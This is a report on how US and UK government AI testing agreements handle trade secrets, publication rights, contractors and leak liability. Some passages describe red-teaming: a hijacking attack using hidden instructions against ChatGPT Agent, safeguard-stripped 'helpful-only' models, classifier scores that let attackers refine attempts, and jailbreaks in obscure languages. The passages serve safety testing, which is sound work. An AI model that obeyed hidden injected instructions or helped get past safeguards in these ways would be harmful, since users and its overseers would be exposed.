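# Publication Rights and Proprietary Information in Government-Industry AI Safety Research Partnerships

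## What government and AI companies exchange when they test models together

Governments test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. In the United States and the United Kingdom, they do much of this testing under voluntary agreements with AI companies, often before a model goes on sale. The company lets government staff see things it hides from its competitors, and the staff learn things about the model that customers, researchers and competitors would also like to know. The two sides therefore use the agreements to decide in advance what stays secret, who may publish the findings and when, what outside helpers must promise, and who bears the loss if a secret gets out.

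### The American and British institutes

The American testers work at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. Their unit began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the government set up after President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, CAISI's duties include making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of national security risks, chiefly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

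The center received a third name in autumn 2026. President Trump had ordered federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the center's 2025 duties almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The 2025 and 2026 agreements use the name CAISI, which is the most convenient label for every period.

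CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In 2026, it lost two directors and stopped publishing its test reports.

The UK government founded the British counterpart, AISI, in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It was the first such body with public backing, according to GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*. Ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and said it would concentrate on weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, not on bias or freedom of speech (*Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, 2025). It moved to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government, under the *Machinery of Government changes* of July 2026.

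Cooperation is voluntary, so a developer can withhold a model from testing. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos 5.1 out of AISI's pre-release testing in September 2026, as eWeek reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

### What each side brings

Developers supply the model itself before its public release. Commercial models are trained to refuse harmful requests, and separate programs called classifiers monitor conversations and block dangerous content. A tester whose requests are all refused learns how well these safeguards work but little about what the model could do without them. Developers therefore frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published in May 2026.

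Two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, have described in some detail what else they handed over. According to *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), OpenAI gave UK AISI prototypes of safeguards not yet in use, "helpful-only" models (variants that answer any request, even a harmful one), internal guidance on what counts as biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for danger. OpenAI also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts, so that testers could keep attacking. According to *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), Anthropic gave both institutes the architecture of its safeguards, records of known weaknesses, its detailed content rules and live classifier scores. An attacker who can see these scores can tell how close an attempt came to getting through and start the next one from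 there.

The government contributes people and knowledge. Anthropic mentions expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling (working out who might attack a system and how). Microsoft goes further in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, calling the necessary national security expertise "uniquely held" by the institutes and the agencies they work with. Microsoft has a commercial reason to flatter its government partners, but the claim is clearly right for some subjects. Much knowledge of nuclear weapons is classified, and a developer's staff cannot easily judge whether a model's answer about them is dangerous. Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which manages the American stockpile, on a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons, and was already using it on live traffic when it published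 *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*. The May 2026 agreements also allow CAISI to test in classified settings, and evaluators from other agencies may take part.

In July 2025, CAISI's staff examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf, and found two security flaws. At first they thought nobody could exploit them. But when they combined the flaws with a hijacking attack, in which hidden instructions take over the AI agent, the attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computers the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. AISI's work on biological safeguards went more slowly, with roughly weekly meetings from May to August 2025 and more than a dozen vulnerability reports.

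Both companies chose what to include in these accounts and had an interest in presenting the partnership favorably. Still, the failures they admit to are specific enough to be believable. OpenAI cautions that real attackers would not have had the access that AISI had. A published report that gives the number of successful attacks without describing the testers' access could therefore make a product look weaker than it is.

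### Four terms from the contracts

A trade secret is information that has economic value because competitors do not know it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The usual example is a soft drink recipe, but an AI developer's training methods or safeguard designs can also qualify. Unlike a patent, a trade secret has no fixed term, but disclosure ends it permanently.

A cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) is a contract under US law for joint research between a federal laboratory and an outside party. The laboratory may contribute staff, equipment and facilities, but it may not pay its partner. For example, a paint maker might supply coatings for a laboratory to test in its weathering chambers, to learn how they age in sunlight. CAISI signed a CRADA in March 2026 with OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for computing on data the user cannot see.

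Third-party evaluators are organisations outside both government and the developer that test models or review safety claims. Developers ask them to sign non-disclosure agreements, which are promises not to pass on what they learn. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from such contracts. Under one of them, most information must be kept confidential for two years after it is disclosed, but a trade secret must be kept confidential for as long as it remains one.

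Pre-publication review gives a party the right to read a draft before its release. A drug company that pays for a university's clinical trial commonly reads the paper before it goes to a journal. The reviewer may be allowed only to remove secrets, or may also have the right to approve the text. OpenAI has the broader right, as it reviews and approves evaluators' publications for factual accuracy as well as confidentiality. Governments also review drafts. NIST, for example, asks members of its AI consortium to submit opinion pieces for clearance.

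### Three kinds of information

The information a developer brings to government testing, the findings of the joint work, and the government's own test material each have different reasons for being kept secret, and those reasons hold for different lengths of time. Arguments over whether "the results" should be public often fail to distinguish the three.

The developer contributes its model, safeguard designs and internal rules, all of which exist before testing begins. They are secret mainly because of their commercial value. NIST's standard template for a two-party CRADA (NIST 2018), written long before NIST had an AI institute, protects confidential scientific, business or financial information that may embody trade secrets. The definition also includes data that the partner produces alone at its own facilities during the project. Whether data is protected can therefore depend as much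 on where a test is run as on its subject. A developer that runs half of an experiment on its own premises, for example, could keep the data from that half confidential.

Findings are the scores, the descriptions of weaknesses and the attacks that worked. The usual worry about publishing them is misuse, because anyone who reads a working "jailbreak", an input that gets a model past its safeguards, could use it. That worry fades once the developer has repaired the fault, which is how OpenAI could describe the attack on ChatGPT Agent two months after the testing. A contract can also restrict publication for commercial reasons. One of the excerpts from OpenAI defines its confidential information to include the outputs of unreleased models and anything an evaluator makes or discovers by using them. The evaluator must therefore keep its own findings secret until the model is public, and even then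 the same clause requires written approval before publication. That contract binds private evaluators, and a government may obtain better terms.

The government's test material consists of questions, answer keys and attack tools, which the developer must not see. If the questions enter a model's training data, either deliberately or because someone carelessly posted them online, the model can score well from memory. The test is then worthless for that model and probably for its successors. NIST is preparing a programme that will offer researchers a "sequestered" testbed, according to its news list. Questions about pathogens or weapons may also need to be kept secret because publishing them could be dangerous.

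One technical approach, which CAISI is pursuing with OpenMined, is to let each side use the other's material without receiving a copy. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) describes rigorous measurement even where data, models or benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) must stay confidential, possibly for reasons of intellectual property, data protection or national security. If the method works at scale, it would reduce what each side has to disclose to run a test, but it would not settle who may publish the score.

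Suppose a testing institute writes a report on a model's knowledge of virology. The report includes the share of questions the model answered correctly, a few sample questions, and a description of the filter that the developer disabled for the test. An editor could remove the sample questions and the filter description and leave the score. Anyone who wants to withhold the score too needs a separate argument, for instance that a malicious reader could use it to choose a model.

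### One consortium and many bilateral agreements

NIST works with developers through two quite different channels, the first of which is a consortium. In the founding notice, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), NIST invited companies, universities, non-profits and other agencies to build a common science of AI measurement, and promised that the work would be "open and transparent". NIST had received more than 600 letters of interest by mid-January 2024, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023), and the consortium brought together over 280 organisations. Members include Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, as well as non-profits and state and local governments, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members*.

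In May 2026 NIST renamed the group the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium and gave it six task groups, whose topics include draft testing standards and templates for documenting models. Each member signs a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) based on a template NIST published in December 2023. The consortium develops methods, and NIST does not use it to evaluate commercial products, according to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*.

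Unreleased models are tested under agreements between one developer and one testing institute. The first American agreements date from August 2024, when Anthropic and OpenAI signed memoranda of understanding that gave the U.S. AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described such memoranda as not legally binding. If that is right, a developer that wants an enforceable promise of secrecy must rely on a non-disclosure agreement, a CRADA or a statute.

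CAISI has since renegotiated both memoranda, as Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Bilateral agreements can also cover joint research. Microsoft plans to develop shared datasets and test procedures with CAISI, and to study with AISI how conversational systems behave towards users in sensitive situations.

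The same company can therefore be bound by the consortium's terms on one project and by a private agreement on another. The public template is a good guide to how NIST handles secrets in research on methods. It does not show what CAISI promised a developer that lent it an unreleased model without safeguards, and such loans involve the most sensitive material exchanged.

### What the parties have to settle

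Whichever channel they use, the parties must first agree which information counts as confidential, whether the developer has to mark it, who may see it and for how long. Information sent before they agree may not be protected. NIST, for example, tells organisations applying to the consortium to leave proprietary information out of their letters because it will not treat anything in them as proprietary.

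The agreement needs separate terms for publication, because a promise to keep the developer's secrets does not determine who may release a score. The parties can let the developer remove secrets, correct errors or refuse publication, and they can set a deadline for its response or set none. If a testing institute has to wait for approval without a deadline, its report on a model may appear after customers have moved on to the next one.

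Contractors, the people and firms outside government that an institute pays for part of the work, complicate both questions. An institute with CAISI's budget can hardly employ a specialist in every kind of weapon and cyber-attack. Each outside specialist it hires is another person who may see the developer's material, and who has no signed agreement with the developer unless someone arranges one.

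The last issue is liability. A leak of a model or safeguard design cannot be undone, so the remaining question is who pays for it: the institute, the contractor whose employee was careless, or the developer that agreed to share the material.

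## How the NIST consortium agreement treats secrets and publication

NIST posted the December 2023 template of its consortium agreement online as an "evaluation copy". Articles 4 and 5, which cover secrets and publication, give members reasonable protection for what they bring to the joint work but almost no control over what NIST publishes about it. Members must also keep their own results confidential until NIST publishes, and the agreement sets no deadline for NIST to do so.

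Much of the agreement's wording is standard, and comparing it with two others helps to identify the unusual terms. One is NIST's *Cooperative Research and Development Agreement* (2018), the template for joint work with a single partner. The other covers a consortium NIST announced in December 2024, made up of laboratories that test dietary supplements.

### What counts as a secret

Under Article 4.1, the member may disclose only the Proprietary Information that the research plan requires, and must mark it as proprietary. A developer helping to compare ways of counting refusals, for example, has no reason to send NIST its training recipe. The limit also benefits NIST by reducing the information it could leak.

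A scientist who opens a marked file two years later can see that its contents are secret. Marking works less well for a remark in a video call or a screenshot pasted into a chat. The 2018 template separates the duty to mark from the definition of Proprietary Information, so a company could argue that an unmarked file was still protected, though it would probably be doing so after a leak. A careful member will send a marked note after any meeting in which it mentioned something sensitive.

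The agreement defines Proprietary Information as confidential scientific, business or financial information that the member developed exclusively at private expense. Because of the word "exclusively", the definition may not cover the part of a start-up's safeguard that was built with a federal grant, and it may cover very little of the work of a university laboratory that depends on grants.

Six exceptions narrow the definition further. They are standard in NIST's agreements, and they remove protection if:

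- NIST already had the information before the member supplied it;
- the information is public, or becomes public through no fault of NIST;
- a third party gives it to NIST without any duty of confidentiality;
- the member discloses it to someone who has no duty to keep it secret;
- NIST discloses it separately with the member's prior written approval;
- NIST develops it independently, without using what the member disclosed.

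Private non-disclosure agreements often contain similar exceptions. The exception for independent development could cause disputes in AI research, because different people often find the same weakness. Suppose a developer tells NIST in a marked memo that its model answers harmful requests written in an obscure language. Government testers might well have tried that anyway. If they find the weakness without seeing the memo, NIST can treat it as its own discovery, but if they have read the memo, it would be hard to prove where the idea came from. NIST could avoid the dispute by writing down its planned attacks before anyone opens the memo.

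### Who may see marked information

NIST promises to use its "best efforts" to keep Proprietary Information confidential, but it does not guarantee that the information will stay secret. If someone breaks into a well-secured NIST server and steals the information, NIST may still have kept its promise. A contract also cannot let NIST withhold what the law requires it to release, although the CRADA statute itself gives a partner's confidential information some protection.

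The agreement also lets NIST circulate Proprietary Information within the federal government. What a company shares with NIST may therefore reach agencies that buy its products or investigate its industry. The arrangement is reasonable because much of the expertise on weapons and cyber-attacks is in other agencies. Still, a developer should assume that other agencies may read the files it sends NIST, as may NIST's contractors, whom article 3.4 covers.

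NIST requires each member's agreement to name every employee who takes part, including those who help only informally and those who never deal with NIST or another member. A new participant cannot start until NIST has returned a signed amendment adding their name. The rule is tedious for a large company, but it creates a record of who was working on the project in case something leaks.

A separate clause, article 4.2, covers sharing between members. NIST's promise of confidentiality binds only NIST, and the consortium includes companies that compete with one another. A developer that wants a competitor to keep something secret needs a promise from that competitor, normally in a non-disclosure agreement. Without one, sharing the information could also end NIST's duty to keep it confidential, because disclosure to someone with no duty of confidentiality is one of the six exceptions to NIST's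 promise.

Article 4.3 preserves whistleblower rights by stating that nothing in the contract alters the rights and duties employees already have under statute or executive order. NIST uses nearly identical text in its other agreements. These rights and duties cover communications with Congress and reports to an inspector general about lawbreaking, gross waste, abuse of authority or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. A NIST scientist who learned from a developer's marked file that a model posed such a danger could therefore report it through those channels despite the marking. The clause creates no new rights, so employees of member companies have only the protection that existing law provides. It also does not authorize anyone to give the file to the press.

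### Who may publish, and when

Articles 4.4 and 4.5 cover Research Results, the recorded data that NIST or a member first produces in the joint work. NIST and the member exchange these results, and NIST intends to publish them with all the other members' results as the Collective Results. Until it does, a member may not disclose Research Results to outsiders, even if its own staff produced the data.

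Before publishing, NIST gives members 30 days to review the draft, but only for Proprietary Information. A developer could, for example, have a description of its filter removed, but could not stop NIST from reporting that the filter let through a tenth of the harmful requests. This right is much weaker than OpenAI's right over its private evaluators, whose publications it approves for accuracy as well as confidentiality. A consortium member can still write to NIST to explain why a number is wrong. NIST has good reason to listen, since its reputation depends on its measurements, but it decides whether to make the correction.

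Companies in the dietary supplement consortium have a protection that the AI agreement lacks. If NIST produces data that relate specifically to a company's contribution, and the data would have been a trade secret or confidential business information had the company supplied them, NIST may not disclose them for five years without the company's written permission. An AI developer that wants to keep a NIST finding confidential must instead show that it reveals something the developer had supplied in confidence. The supplement consortium also publishes each laboratory's results under a code number instead of its name.

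The AI agreement could lead to a dispute over data that a member produces for the joint project in its own laboratory and with its own money. Such data are Research Results, but they might also meet the definition of Proprietary Information, since the member paid for them. Under the 2018 template the company would have a strong case, because that definition expressly includes data the partner creates alone at its own facilities. Its case is weaker in the consortium, where NIST supervises the work and contributes to it. NIST could argue that the data are therefore not the product of private money alone, and that the duty to exchange and publish results would mean little if members could exempt whatever they measured in their own laboratories. NIST's reading seems to fit the agreement's purpose better, but a member with valuable data would be wise to settle the point in writing before the experiment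 begins.

The bigger problem is that members must stay silent until NIST publishes the Collective Results, and the agreement sets no deadline for publication. A member may therefore have to hold a paper indefinitely, even if no one breaches the agreement.

Making members wait to publish is sensible. In the dietary supplement programme, NIST may send laboratories blinded samples with known contents, and a laboratory that published early could reveal the answer to others still testing. An early AI paper can cause a similar problem if it reveals the test questions. Joint publication also makes it harder for a company to release a flattering score while the unflattering ones are still in draft. But none of these reasons requires an unlimited wait. The 2018 template has no such hold, and either side may publish once the other has had 30 days to check the draft. A consortium needs more coordination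 than a partnership of two, so a fixed limit of perhaps a year would be a reasonable compromise.

It is also not entirely clear what ends the wait. The Collective Results are the combined results of *all* members, so on a strict reading, a group that finished its experiments in spring would have to wait for every other group in the consortium. A more practical reading is that NIST can publish one project at a time, and each publication frees the members who worked on it. It is also unclear how much NIST must publish. NIST (2024) posted an account of the consortium's work that December, with "key takeaways" on how to evaluate whether models could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. A member that worked on this topic might reasonably ask whether a few lines on a web page counted as publication of the results, which would allow it to release its own data.

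These questions became more pressing as the consortium slowed down. The consortium began work in January 2024. At the end of that year, NIST was not accepting new members. It expected to reopen applications in 2025 but did not issue a new call until May 2026. At that point it expected activities to resume "in earnest" that August, and it is restarting the chemical and biological group. A member with unpublished data from 2024 could have waited two years, and by then the models it had studied would have been out of date.

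### Inventions and national security tests

Article 5.1 puts inventions and writings from the joint work in the public domain, so anybody may use them without permission or payment. Under NIST's ordinary terms, set out in the 2018 template, each side instead owns what its staff invent, and the company gets an option on a licence, which can be exclusive, to NIST's share. That option comes from the CRADA statute. In the dietary supplement agreement, the company acknowledges that NIST has offered the licence and declines it in the same sentence.

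Giving up patents also removes one reason for secrecy. An inventor who publishes before filing an application can lose the right to a patent, in many countries immediately. The 2018 template therefore lets each side check the other's drafts for patentable ideas as well as secrets. Consortium members have no patents to protect in the joint work, so they can review a draft for Proprietary Information alone.

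Under this rule, however, a company has little reason to do its most inventive work inside the consortium. A developer that expects to find a valuable new safeguard will probably develop it on its own first, at its own expense, and bring only the problem of how to measure it, which suits the consortium's focus on measurement. The rule could also complicate publication in journals that ask authors to transfer copyright, because a public-domain paper has no copyright to transfer.

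Article 4.6 excludes the most sensitive work from these arrangements. If NIST wants to test a specific model for national security risks, it does so under a separate agreement. PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026) summarises a related provision in the May 2026 consortium notice, which covers research groups on national security. NIST alone decides who may join these groups, and members must accept additional security requirements. NIST will settle the rules for classified work later.

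The exception makes it much easier for developers to accept NIST's control over publication. A company can do without a veto over a paper on test methods when its unreleased model's score on bioweapons questions falls under another contract. But methods and results can't always be separated cleanly, because researchers can hardly show that a new test works without trying it on a model, which produces data about that model. The chemical and biological group is the most likely to run into this problem, since its purpose is to share insights on evaluation methods. It could use an older open model, or describe the method without the scores.

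### From a marked file to a published paper

A hypothetical example shows how the clauses work together. A small firm joins the consortium under the 2023 template and contributes a prototype filter that blocks harmful requests before they reach a chatbot. NIST and the firm use it to compare two ways of counting the harmful requests a filter misses.

| Date | What happens | Position under the agreement |
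|---|---|---|
| 4 March 2024 | The firm sends NIST a ten-page description of the filter and marks it as proprietary. | NIST must use its best efforts to keep the description secret, but may circulate it within the federal government. |
| 1 April to 28 June | The two sides run the tests. The filter misses 12% of harmful requests by one count and 19% by the other. | The scores are Research Results, and both sides receive them. |
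| 15 July | The firm finishes its own paper. | It may not publish, because NIST has not yet published the Collective Results. |
| 3 September | NIST circulates its draft. | The 30-day review begins. |
| 3 October | The review ends. The firm has found a paragraph taken from its marked description, and has also complained about the 19%. | The paragraph is a proper subject for the review. The firm has no right to have the score removed. |
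| 21 October | NIST publishes the Collective Results. | The firm's duty of silence ends. |
| 22 October | The firm publishes its paper. | The paper may include the scores and the firm's reasons for preferring the lower one. |

The firm waited a little over three months, only slightly longer than many journals take to review an article. But every date after 15 July depended on NIST. Suppose instead that NIST moves its staff to another project and circulates no draft. Because of the delay, the firm gives 30 days' notice on 2 December 2024, and its membership ends on 1 January 2025.

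Whether the firm may now publish is unclear. Many contracts contain a survival clause, which lists the duties that continue after the contract ends. The 2018 template has one that covers both Proprietary Information and publication, but the consortium template has none. The firm could argue that its duty of silence came from the agreement and ended with it. NIST could reply that the duty lasts until the Collective Results are published, and that otherwise a member could escape it by resigning. Courts sometimes enforce a duty after a contract has ended if the parties evidently meant it to last.

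The firm should be careful about arguing that its duty of silence ended on 1 January, because NIST's promise to protect the ten-page description comes from the same agreement. If the firm's duty ended that day, NIST's may have too, and the firm would have to rely on the statutes that protect business secrets in government hands. The safest course is to ask NIST, before leaving, for written permission to publish and written confirmation that the marked description will stay confidential. The firm would not need to ask if the template had included a one-sentence clause saying which duties survive the end of the agreement.

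### A simpler bargain in the ARIA programme

NIST has also used a much simpler agreement, the *ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) Data Transfer Agreement*, which is not a CRADA. It covers NIST's ARIA programme, which studies how people interact with chatbots. A participating company keeps its system on its own servers and gives NIST the login credentials and a small piece of connecting software. Test users talk to the system through a NIST website. The pilot tasks are harmless: discussing television programmes without spoilers, planning meals and finding routes. NIST checks that the system works as the company claims, has people attack its safeguards, and observes ordinary users.

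The agreement divides the material into two classes. The credentials and connecting software are proprietary. NIST may use them only for the research and must delete them within 60 days of the research ending, though it may keep one copy as a record. The system's answers are non-proprietary, and the agreement covers only systems whose answers the company is willing to treat this way. NIST may publish those answers at its discretion, along with the users' questions, the assessors' scores and its own analysis, after contractors have removed details that identify the users and assessors. It may also share this material with other companies in the programme. The agreement gives the company no period to review a draft before publication.

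The company has much less freedom. Once the project ends, it may release its own system's answers but not the users' side of the conversations. It may leave on 30 days' notice, and NIST must stop using the system within those 30 days. The agreement expressly lets NIST keep using answers the system has already produced, so a company cannot withdraw its data by leaving when the results look bad. The consortium template would benefit from a similarly clear rule.

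These terms favour publication more than the consortium's do, and they are easier to apply. Nobody has to search a draft for secrets if the parties agreed beforehand that the conversations contain none. But a company will be far less willing to give up its claim to the answers of an unreleased model without safeguards than to its chatbot's meal plans, because those answers may reveal what it is about to sell and may be dangerous in themselves. OpenAI's contract with private evaluators treats the outputs of unreleased models as confidential for similar reasons. NIST also describes ARIA as exploratory research and does not use it for oversight or certification, so a bad result has no direct official consequences. The agreement, which expires on 1 February 2027, is a good model for testing products already on sale, but it would need substantial rewriting for anything more sensitive.

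### What changed in 2026

On 29 May 2026, NIST (2026) announced the consortium's new name and scope in a Federal Register notice (2026-10779). The consortium would now develop measurements that promote the development and use of AI, in line with the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. According to the notice, existing members did not have to reapply, but NIST "may" ask them to sign amendments reflecting the new direction. NIST's press release that day said they "must" sign. By the end of July, NIST had sent draft amendments to all the original members whose agreements were still active.

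The amended agreement did change the terms in at least one respect, by restricting what members can say publicly about the consortium to a single approved paragraph. In that paragraph, the member states that it is working with NIST on a new science of measurement, and that NIST does not evaluate commercial products in the consortium or endorse any product. NIST warns that it will take "appropriate action" against members who make further public statements. Members may share news about the consortium on social media only if it originally came from NIST.

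Some of this is ordinary caution. A company could easily advertise its membership, and customers might believe that the government had approved its product. But the restriction is hard to reconcile with the right to publish results. The imaginary firm's paper of 22 October would have to go beyond the approved paragraph to explain that NIST and the firm ran the tests together, how they ran them and why the two counts differed. The most sensible interpretation is that the paragraph controls publicity and article 4.5 controls research papers. A member would be wise to get NIST to confirm this before submitting anything, especially as NIST also wants to clear opinion pieces.

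There is no sign that NIST changed the rules on Proprietary Information, the 30-day review or the wait for the Collective Results. PolicyRisk's list of the notice's main provisions mentions proprietary information only in connection with letters of interest, and does not mention the review or the wait. NIST presents the amendment mainly as a change of direction. This evidence is weak because outsiders cannot compare the original and amended texts. NIST offers the current template to "qualifying applicants" and promises the full list of the consortium's activities, goals and outcomes to members. The restriction may not last, since NIST (2023) also promised the original template only to applicants and then posted a copy for everyone.

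NIST could clear up most of the uncertainty by posting the amended agreement too. Letting only applicants read the contract fits poorly with NIST's founding promise of open and transparent work, which it repeats on the consortium's general page.

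## Contractors, non-disclosure agreements and liability for leaks

If a secret leaks from the consortium, the member that owned it will probably bear most of the loss. NIST accepts no liability for leaks by its contractors, and the agreement excludes the kinds of damages that a leaked secret usually causes. Federal law fills some of the gaps, but courts have disagreed about which claims an owner can bring, and some owners who proved that the government was at fault still received nothing.

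### What contractors may see

NIST uses contractors for some of its research. Companies that sign the sample agreement for NIST's *Food Nutrition and Safety (FNS) Measurements and Methods Consortium* acknowledge that contractors' employees, subcontractors or consultants may do some or all of the planned work. In AI research, a contractor might be a two-person consultancy that writes attack prompts or a large firm that runs NIST's computers. Some contractors may compete with consortium members to sell testing services.

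Article 3.4 of the AI consortium agreement lets NIST share information it receives from members with contractors, except for Proprietary Information, which is confidential material that a member developed exclusively at private expense. NIST may therefore send a file marked as proprietary to another federal agency but not to its own contractor.

A contractor sometimes needs a member's proprietary information to do its job. Suppose NIST hires a consultant to find out why a member's safeguard slows down a chatbot. The consultant can measure the delay without seeing the safeguard's design, but needs the design to explain the delay. Article 3.4 allows the member and the contractor to sign their own non-disclosure agreement, and the member can then share the design. The member can also refuse and accept a less informative result.

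A member could base its contract on NIST's *Non-Disclosure Agreement for Receipt of Proprietary Information* (2016), which NIST uses when it receives secrets. The completed form includes a detailed description of the information that does not reveal the secret, and the names of the NIST representatives who will receive the information. Both would be useful in a lawsuit, where the owner has to prove what it disclosed and to whom. But the contractor has a reason to refuse, because NIST pays for its work and the agreement would expose it to a claim from a company that pays it nothing.

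Article 3.4 disclaims NIST's liability if a contractor discloses information without authorisation. This is common in NIST's consortium agreements. In its cybersecurity centre's agreement, NIST accepts responsibility for its own employees only as far as federal tort law permits, and none for its contractors' conduct. That agreement does at least name the contractors in an appendix, and members can ask for an updated list of the contractor's staff. NIST has accepted more responsibility elsewhere. Under the *ARIA Data Transfer Agreement Reference*, for example, NIST "shall remain responsible for its obligations" even when it delegates them to contractors.

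The disclaimer is easy to justify when the member itself gave the contractor the secret, under an agreement the member negotiated. It is harder to apply when NIST forwards a marked file to a contractor by mistake and the contractor then leaks it. NIST has broken article 3.4 before the contractor does anything, so the member can argue that the disclaimer does not excuse NIST's own error. The text also leaves room for NIST to reply that the disclaimer covers the loss because it came from the contractor's disclosure.

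### Three clauses that limit recovery

Article 7.8 rules out claims for lost profits and consequential damages, meaning losses a breach causes beyond the value of the promised performance. If a caterer fails to turn up, the cost of hiring another at short notice is a direct loss, while the loss of a contract the host hoped to win over dinner is consequential. Nearly all the harm from a leaked trade secret is consequential, because a secret is valuable for the business it brings in.

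Under article 7.2, the member indemnifies the government, meaning it promises to cover the government's losses, except for gross negligence or wrongful acts. This usually matters when an outsider sues. Suppose a member's test method includes a component that belongs to a university, and the university sues the government after a leak. The government could ask the member to pay. The member would probably reply that the leak was a wrongful act, but it is unclear whether an ordinary breach of contract qualifies, or whether a contractor's carelessness counts against the government.

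Article 4.1 also releases NIST from liability for disclosures the law requires, such as those a court orders. But the release should not protect NIST if the agency hands over a file in response to a lawyer's written request that it was free to refuse.

### Criminal penalties for government employees

The Trade Secrets Act, section 1905 of the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, makes it a crime for federal officers and employees to disclose trade secrets they learn in their work, unless the law authorises the disclosure. Offenders lose their jobs and face a fine, up to a year in prison, or both. The Act also covers a few other groups, including private-sector employees assigned to an agency under a particular exchange programme, but it does not cover contractors generally. *Protection Of Government Property*, the U.S. Department of Justice's archived guidance for prosecutors,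 lists the defendant's status as an officer or employee of the United States among the things prosecutors must prove.

A NIST scientist could therefore go to prison for leaking a marked file, but a consultant working at NIST who leaked the same file would not commit this offence. Congress has closed that gap in other fields. The federal pesticide law, for example, makes it a crime for contractors as well as employees to wrongfully disclose a manufacturer's secrets.

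Even against employees, the Act is a limited deterrent. TRAC's *Disclosure of confidential information generally*, a page of federal enforcement data, showed two prosecutions under section 1905 in fiscal year 2026, as of August. This could mean that leaks are rare or that prosecutors seldom pursue them. A conviction also does not compensate the owner of the leaked information.

### Suing the government for a tort

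The federal government is immune from lawsuits unless Congress consents. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows many claims for torts (civil wrongs other than breach of contract) that federal employees commit in the course of their work. The Act keeps immunity for decisions that involve policy judgement and for certain deliberate wrongs, such as libel and deceit.

A lawsuit over an accidental disclosure by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tested whether the Act covers leaked trade secrets. In August 2000, the agency approved a thyroid drug made by Jerome Stevens, a small New York company. The next day it posted the company's manufacturing secrets on its website, including the order in which workers combine the ingredients. The company noticed in December, and the FDA took until late January to remove everything. Jerome Stevens sued for more than $1.3 billion.

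The trial court dismissed the case, but an appeals court revived the claims over the leak. In *Jerome Stevens Pharmaceuticals, Inc. v. Food & Drug Administration*, Judge Rogers (2005) explained that the policy exception did not apply because federal law forbade the disclosure and left employees no choice to make. Misappropriation of trade secrets was also not on the list of excluded wrongs. The ruling allowed the company to try to prove that it had lost money, but did not establish that it had. The FDA maintained that no competitor had used the information in its own application.

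A consortium member may be unable to use this precedent, because it has a contract with the government and Jerome Stevens did not. In *United States Marine, Inc. v. United States*, the Navy had given the designs of a special-operations boat to competitors of the two companies that owned them, although the drawings carried a legend restricting their use. A district court awarded the owners $1.46 million in tort, but the Fifth Circuit (2012) set the award aside. It agreed that the Tort Claims Act covers misappropriation of trade secrets, but held that these claims were really about a contract and belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears money claims against the government. According to Bishop (2013), in *Fed. Circ. Finds Navy Trade Secrets Case Belongs In CFC*, the Federal Circuit upheld the transfer in *U.S. Marine, Inc. v. United States* (2013) only because it could not call the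 Fifth Circuit's ruling clearly wrong.

One of the owners had no contract with the Navy. The dissenting judge feared that the new court would treat this owner's claim as a tort, which that court cannot hear, and leave the owner with no remedy. The fear was reasonable because, according to the Federal Bar Association (2012), the government argued in another case, *Demodulation*, that trade secret claims outside a contract are torts. The owner could therefore lose in both courts, if the first treated its claim as contractual and the new one treated it as a tort.

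The Ninth Circuit ruled in 2023 that most trade secret claims by federal contractors against agencies belong in the Court of Federal Claims or before an agency's board of contract appeals, as IP Update reported. The ruling rests on the Contract Disputes Act and did not concern a CRADA. But a NIST member's case would depend on what NIST promised in articles 3.4 and 4.1, so a court would probably treat it as a contract claim. Article 7.8 would then limit the damages.

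### The Air Force and the bomb conveyor

The best precedent for a member is a dispute over a CRADA. Spectrum, a Florida manufacturer, redesigned at its own expense a conveyor that Air Force crews use to assemble bombs. In October 2000 it signed a CRADA with the Air Force to refine and test the improvements. Spectrum marked nearly all the drawings it shared as proprietary and stencilled its name on the prototypes in bright orange paint.

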